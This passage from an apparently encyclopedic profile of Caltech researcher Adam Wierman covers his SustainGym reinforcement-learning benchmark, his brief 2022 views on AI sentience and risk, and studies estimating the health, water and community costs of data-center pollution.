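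Other researchers have extended the framework to more energy problems. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) uses predictions of what battery wear will cost, and *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) uses advice on how much electricity to buy at each step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) instead enforces safety limits while a learned controller runs. Its conclusion is close to Wierman's 2022 view that learning alone is not enough for complex engineered systems.

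### SustainGym

Wierman also thought machine learning researchers were testing their methods on the wrong problems. They commonly try new reinforcement learning algorithms on Atari games and other toy tasks, which are easy to obtain and run, whereas grid data is often confidential. In June 2022, he said his group would release realistic energy problems in the same software format, so that researchers could test an algorithm on a charging network as easily as on a game.

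*SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Wierman wrote with eleven co-authors, describes the resulting suite of five simulated environments. In the first, a program controls electric-vehicle charging at Caltech or the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the others, it bids in an electricity market on behalf of a large battery, sets hourly capacity limits for a data center loosely modelled on Google's, runs the turbines of a gas power plant, or heats the rooms of a building. Three of the environments penalize the program for the carbon dioxide its choices cause, using records of how much California's emissions rise with each extra unit of electricity demand.

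In his slides for the talk *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Sustainable Systems*, Wierman lists three things that energy systems must deal with: physical constraints, changing conditions and control spread over many agents. Electric-vehicle charging involves all three. At Caltech, a program sets the charging rate at each of 54 stations every five minutes. The stations share a network that cannot supply them all at full power, and each accepts only certain rates. Drivers say when they expect to leave, but some stay longer. Their habits also change. Use of Caltech's chargers dropped to zero when Covid arrived and recovered when people returned to the office. If each station has its own controller, that controller receives information about the other cars only after a delay.

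Yeh and colleagues found that most of the standard reinforcement learning algorithms they tried charged cars no better than a program that chose rates at random. The exception treated each station as a separate decision-maker and picked from five fixed rates. No algorithm beat all the others across the environments. Where the team could test them, controllers that plan ahead with an explicit model of the system were more consistent than most of the learning algorithms.

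Changing habits explain little of the failure on charging. Programs trained on 2021 data did only slightly better in 2021 conditions than programs trained on 2019 data. In the other environments, changed conditions had a negligible effect for the data center and a large one for the building. At the gas plant, programs trained with a lot of wind power on the grid did worse in those conditions than programs trained with none. The team suspected that the more variable setting was harder to learn from.

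These results are for standard methods from 2023, tested in simulation. The environments also leave out water use and air pollutants other than carbon dioxide, although Wierman began publishing on air pollution soon afterwards. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) mentions the suite as a standard way to compare algorithms, but uses its own simulation.

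### Sentience and catastrophic risk

Wierman's only known public remarks on wider fears about AI also come from the oral history. He made them on 24 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Google employee had recently claimed that one of the company's AI systems was sentient, and Zierler asked whether Wierman found such questions useful or fun.

Wierman called the discussion "distracting from actually making progress and thinking carefully", and said that most of it became an argument over undefined terms. He took the same view of the "doom-and-gloom perspective". "After all, these things are just optimization solvers," he said. He preferred to ask what constraints to put on their solutions, and which guarantees to demand in which situations.

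Zierler then asked whether AI might one day be unwilling to be a tool. Wierman said this was tough to answer, but that he didn't see it as "a near-term situation that we need to worry about". When Zierler asked if "near-term" meant within his lifetime, Wierman said yes, and added that there were "much more likely and significant fears that we should have".

This fits with his remark in the same conversation that he was "terrified" of AI running the grid. He worried about a tool that fails in ways nobody can predict, and he thought engineers could work on that problem directly. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about sentience or catastrophic risk since, so it is unclear whether the systems that followed ChatGPT have changed his mind.

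## Health costs of data center pollution and advice to communities

For most of his career, Wierman measured the environmental impact of data centers by their electricity use and carbon emissions. The AI building boom turned his attention to the places that host them. In 2024, he told Caltech that companies such as OpenAI were planning campuses that would each draw a gigawatt, as much as a medium-sized city, and that developers were moving into "moderate-size cities" with little experience of data centers. Residents could face higher water and electricity rates, and few would get permanent jobs. They would also live near the backup generators, usually diesel, that power a data center when the grid fails. Operators also have to run these generators regularly for maintenance.

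In December 2024, Wierman, Shaolei Ren, Yuelin Han, Zhifeng Wu and Pengfei Li published an estimate of how air pollution from data centers affects people's health. When Caltech announced the study, Wierman said that carbon and water were important but "not what's going to impact the local communities". He later came to see water as a local problem too.

### Sharing the burden between regions

Wierman and Ren had already studied who is harmed by computing's environmental effects. In *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing* (2023), they and two co-authors returned to the practice of sending work to whichever site is cheapest or cleanest, and examined how it affects the region harmed most.

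Suppose one way of dividing work among data centers does 10, 10 and 60 units of environmental damage in three regions, and another does 30 in each. A program that minimizes total damage picks the first, because 80 is less than 90. Wierman and Ren's method also penalizes damage in the worst-hit region, so it may pick the second. In their simulation of ten data centers answering requests to a large language model, existing load balancing could widen the gap between regions, while their method narrowed it.

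The paper counted carbon and water. Carbon is an odd measure of a region's burden, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while soot and smog do most of their harm to people downwind.

### From electricity to deaths

The health study traces pollution from its source to the people who breathe it. The team first estimated data centers' electricity use from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's records and forecasts, and their generators' emissions from the air quality permits that operators must obtain. They estimated the pollution from grid electricity by multiplying consumption by the amount the region's power plants release per kilowatt-hour.

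The three pollutants that matter most are PM2.5, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. PM2.5 consists of airborne particles under 2.5 micrometres across, which enter the lungs and bloodstream. Sulfur dioxide comes mostly from coal, while nitrogen oxides come from burning any fossil fuel. Both gases react in the air to form more PM2.5, and nitrogen oxides also help to form ozone.

The team used COBRA, a screening tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to work out where the pollution goes. COBRA uses a simplified model of wind and atmospheric chemistry to estimate how much pollution rises in each county. For power plants, the model's results correlate closely (0.92) with those of far more detailed simulations.

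COBRA then combines the rise in pollution with the number of people exposed and their existing health risks. For deaths from PM2.5, a standard formula is

extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in PM2.5))

where β comes from studies that follow large groups of people for years. Masley, in *A crash course on US air pollution*, the first of four blog posts on data centers and air quality, puts the effect of a lasting rise of 10 micrograms per cubic metre at 5–8% more deaths a year. Take a county with 1,000 deaths a year where PM2.5 rises by 0.1 micrograms. At 6% per 10 micrograms, the formula gives about 0.6 extra deaths. Nobody could find that in the county's records, but small increases across hundreds of counties add up.

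The last step converts deaths and illnesses into dollars. Economists value a death by how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or how much extra they must be paid to accept a slightly higher risk. At $10 million per death, the county's loss is about $6 million a year, though this is not an amount that households pay in medical bills.

The team also used the method to estimate the health cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 at each of 13 Meta sites in the US. The cost was $0.23 million in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.5 million in Altoona, Iowa, where it exceeded the $2.1 million electricity bill. Generating the electricity for the Iowa site released about 2.5 times as much PM2.5 and nitrogen oxides and six times as much sulfur dioxide as for the Oregon site, but the health cost was 11 times as high. The rest of the difference depends on the wind and on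 how many people live downwind.

### What changed between versions

The first version used a growth forecast from the consultancy McKinsey to project about 1,300 deaths a year by 2030, within a range of 940 to 1,590, and a cost of about $20 billion. The latest version uses the Berkeley laboratory's forecast instead and projects a cost above $20 billion in 2028.

The team now describes the result more cautiously, calling the national impact "modest" in the latest version and stressing how unevenly it falls. Masley puts US deaths from outdoor air pollution at about 83,000 a year, so 1,300 deaths would be less than 2% of the total. Masley thinks the study is "easy to misread" and expects data centers to cause serious local problems but not to stand out nationally.

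The inequality figures also look milder than before, mainly because the comparison changed. The first version emphasized that households in the worst-hit county bore about 200 times the cost of those in the least affected county. The latest version puts the cost in the worst-hit counties at about seven times the national average. The first version's figures give nearly the same ratio, since the cost equaled almost eight months of electricity bills in the worst-hit counties and about one month on average. Seven times the average would be roughly $1,000 per household a year.

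The title has also changed, from the health impact of "AI" in 2024 to that of "data centers" now. The new title fits the method better because the electricity figures cover everything data centers do, including email, video and online shopping. The main totals also leave out pollution from making chips, which readers might have expected from the first title.

### Scheduling by health cost

The study proposes health-informed computing, in which a company includes health costs when deciding where to run a job. For each kilowatt-hour at each site, the scheduler adds the price of electricity, the estimated health cost and a charge for carbon. It then fills the sites with the lowest totals first.

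The data suggest that a company that already schedules its computing to cut carbon emissions won't automatically get the health benefit too. Across 114 US grid regions, the correlation between average carbon emissions and average health cost per unit of electricity was only 0.29. In 110 of the regions, health costs also varied more from hour to hour than carbon emissions did, since they depend on the weather as well as on which power plants are running.

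The team simulated a company with several sites, each able to take up to twice its normal load. The changes below are relative to leaving the work where it was:

| What the scheduler minimizes | Health cost | Carbon | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | +4% | −11% | +1% |
| Health cost only | −44% | about 0 | −3% |
| All three, with carbon at $200 a ton | −33% | −7% | −4% |

Minimizing carbon alone slightly raised the health cost. Counting all three kept more than half of the carbon savings and cut the health cost by a third.

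Few companies have that much room to move work. When each site could take only 20% more than its normal load, the health saving in the last row fell to 11%. The simulation also leaves out the cost of the spare servers and grid connections that make the moves possible. A scheduler that minimizes total harm will tend to send pollution towards places where fewer people live. The team warns that this can deepen existing inequalities, the problem Wierman and Ren tried to solve in their 2023 paper.

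### How firm is the estimate?

The national figure depends on how one divides a grid's pollution among its customers. The team used average emissions, which give data centers a share of the pollution equal to their share of the electricity. The alternative is marginal emissions, those of the plant that raises its output when demand rises. If a region gets 70% of its power from nuclear and wind and 30% from gas, but only the gas plants can respond to new demand, the marginal rate is more than three times the average. In a region that burns a lot of coal but meets new demand with gas, the marginal rate may be lower than the average. The $20 billion is therefore data centers' proportional share of the damage, not the amount that would disappear if they shut down.

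The team also ignored the renewable energy credits that companies buy, because a wind farm in another state doesn't clean the air for people living downwind of a coal plant.

Generator use is harder to estimate. The first version estimated that Virginia's backup generators cause $190–260 million of harm a year, assuming they emit a tenth of what their permits allow. If they emitted the permitted maximum, the figure would be ten times as high. This uncertainty matters a great deal to the neighbours but less to the national total, since generators accounted for only about 4% of the health cost in 2019.

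That share could rise, because developers who can't wait for a grid connection now install gas turbines and run them all the time. The best evidence comes from SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a data center near Memphis whose turbines stand just across the state line in Mississippi. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the site. From April to July 2026, levels within 5 km were about 50% higher than in the two previous years. No other urban location among the 656 they examined had such an unusual increase.

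Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about four deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi, which authorized the turbines. Using a newer study of how PM2.5 affects mortality would nearly double that number, and neither figure includes soot from the turbines themselves or asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide. Turbines without catalytic controls emitted 0.46 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour and those with controls emitted 0.04 kg, compared with 0.18 kg for the grid plants that would otherwise have raised their output. Estimates that treat on-site power as occasional backup will therefore miss a growing source of pollution, though how much they miss depends on whether regulators require the controls.

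The 2028 forecast is also uncertain because the Berkeley laboratory expects data centers to use anywhere from 325 to 580 terawatt-hours that year. An earlier version of the health study put the cost at $6.7 billion for 2023, when data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours. At the same cost per terawatt-hour, the 2028 total would be between about $12 billion and $22 billion, so the headline figure implies growth near the top of the range. Cleaner power plants would reduce the cost, but utilities are also keeping old plants open to meet demand. Virginia's largest utility plans to run more than 2,000 megawatts of coal capacity until 2039 and to build nearly 6,000 megawatts of gas capacity.

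The value placed on a death matters about as much. The study's totals work out to roughly $15 million per death, including the cost of illness. At $10 million per death, 1,300 deaths would cost $13 billion.

### Muller's $25 billion

An independent estimate of the damage from data centers' air pollution is lower than that of Wierman's team. In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Carnegie Mellon economist Nicholas Muller (2026) used the location and power use of about 2,800 data centers to estimate their environmental damage in 2025 at $24.6 billion. That is similar to Wierman and Ren's total, but 80% of it comes from greenhouse gases, which their total doesn't include. Muller's figure for air pollution alone is about $5 billion, less than the $6.7 billion that Wierman's team estimated for 2023, when data centers used much less electricity.

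Muller finds about half as much harm to health per unit of electricity. He counts only deaths, values each at $10 million, and uses a different pollution model and newer data on power plants. When he used a higher estimate of PM2.5's deadliness in a sensitivity test, his air pollution figure more than doubled, to about $11 billion. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but their agreement isn't evidence that the choices they share, such as using average emissions, are right.

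Muller also tried to separate the damage from AI from that of other computing. *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026) reports that AI accounted for $3.7 billion, or about 15% of the total. If AI raised US output by 0.5%, Muller calculated, the damage from AI would equal 2.4% of the gain. That may justify building data centers, but the people who breathe the pollution are often not the ones who benefit.

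### Water on the hottest days

Wierman and Ren's work on water also distinguishes between national totals and local limits. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which the two co-wrote, estimates that data centers will take only about 1% of the US public water supply in 2030. But many data centers use most of their water for evaporative cooling on the hottest days, when everyone else's demand peaks too. On its peak day, a data center often uses six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times.

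A center that uses an average of 200,000 gallons of water a day may thus need pipes and treatment plants that can deliver 1.2 million. Han and colleagues calculate that data centers will need 697–1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030 if they keep using water as they did in 2024. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million. If the industry cut its water use per unit of computing by 10% a year, the need would fall to 227–604 million. Some places cannot meet even one request. When a developer in Newton County, Georgia, asked for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority replied, "we just don't have the water".

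Cooling without water uses more electricity just when the grid is under most strain, and fossil-fuel plants may supply the extra power. Han and colleagues suggest that companies report their peak water use and become "Pipe Neutral", which means leaving a town with as much spare capacity for its own growth as it had before they came.

### Advice to towns

Wierman told Caltech in 2026 that data centers are a necessary part of the modern world and have the money and flexibility to improve old infrastructure. He does not want towns to refuse them outright, but he worries that the rush to build them to compete with China damages local communities. He called this rush a "move-quick-and-break-things approach".

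Wierman advises towns to find out the costs, which developers often hide, and to make the developer pay for them. Government Technology's *Can AI Data Centers Be Built Without Burdening Communities?* (2026) lists some of his conditions: the developer should build its own solar-powered generation, pay for a reservoir or other new water supply, and perhaps invest in local schools. He also recommends replacing diesel generators with large batteries, which would remove the fumes and noise.

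The solar condition would be hard to meet in a city. A 100-megawatt data center that runs day and night needs about 400 megawatts of panels, which cover about three square miles, plus batteries for the night. Batteries alone are more practical, and they can help the grid by storing surplus power. In *A Question of Fit*, a report from a Caltech policy center, Kassir (2026) cautions that a battery does little for the public if the company runs it only for its own benefit. Kassir advises towns to settle such terms before approving a project, because they lose most of their bargaining power afterwards.

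Wierman has had a professional interest in this solution. In the 2024 interview, he said he sat on the advisory board of Verrus, a start-up planning data centers that use storage and flexible scheduling to support the grid, and had consulted for the investment firm behind it. Neither Caltech's 2026 interview nor Government Technology's article mentions the connection. His case for batteries predates the company and follows from his research, but the connection is relevant to a town weighing his advice.

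### The vote in Monterey Park

Monterey Park, a few miles from Caltech, banned data centers instead of bargaining with developers. A developer had proposed one with 24 diesel generators, on a site that Caltech describes as 65 feet from a residential community. In June 2026, 86% of voters backed the ban. According to Government Technology, Monterey Park was the first US city to permanently ban data centers by public vote.

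Later that month, Caltech held a workshop for local officials at which the city's mayor and Doug Carstens, a lawyer for the ban's supporters, described the campaign. Carstens called the project "a fairly typical data center proposal in an especially aggravating location". Wierman spoke in the second half about the harm data centers can do and how they could become partners in improving infrastructure.

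Councilmember Jose Sanchez, who opposed the project, told Government Technology that he knew the city would lose revenue, but that residents were worried about their water and their bills. "Fresh drinking water should be used by humans, not by machines," he said. In neighbouring Alhambra, the council voted in July to put a similar ban on the November ballot. Amy Wong, whose group campaigned for the ban, cited noise, air pollution and the cost of living.

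Wierman suspects that much of the opposition is to AI itself and the jobs it may take. That may be true of some voters, but Sanchez and Wong objected to the same local harms that Wierman lists. They disagree with him about whether a city can trust a developer to prevent those harms, and whether money can make up for them. He partly agrees with them about water, and said that about 80% of the data centers built in 2025 were in drought areas.

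A host town can demand batteries, quieter cooling and new pipes, but his own research also shows that most of the health cost comes from power plants elsewhere. In the first version of the study, the ten counties with the highest cost per household were all in West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. All had incomes below the national median, and many of the hardest-hit communities had no large data centers to tax. The team recommended in 2024 that technology companies compensate such places. A city council in California has no reason to ask for that, and the counties downwind are not part of its negotiations.
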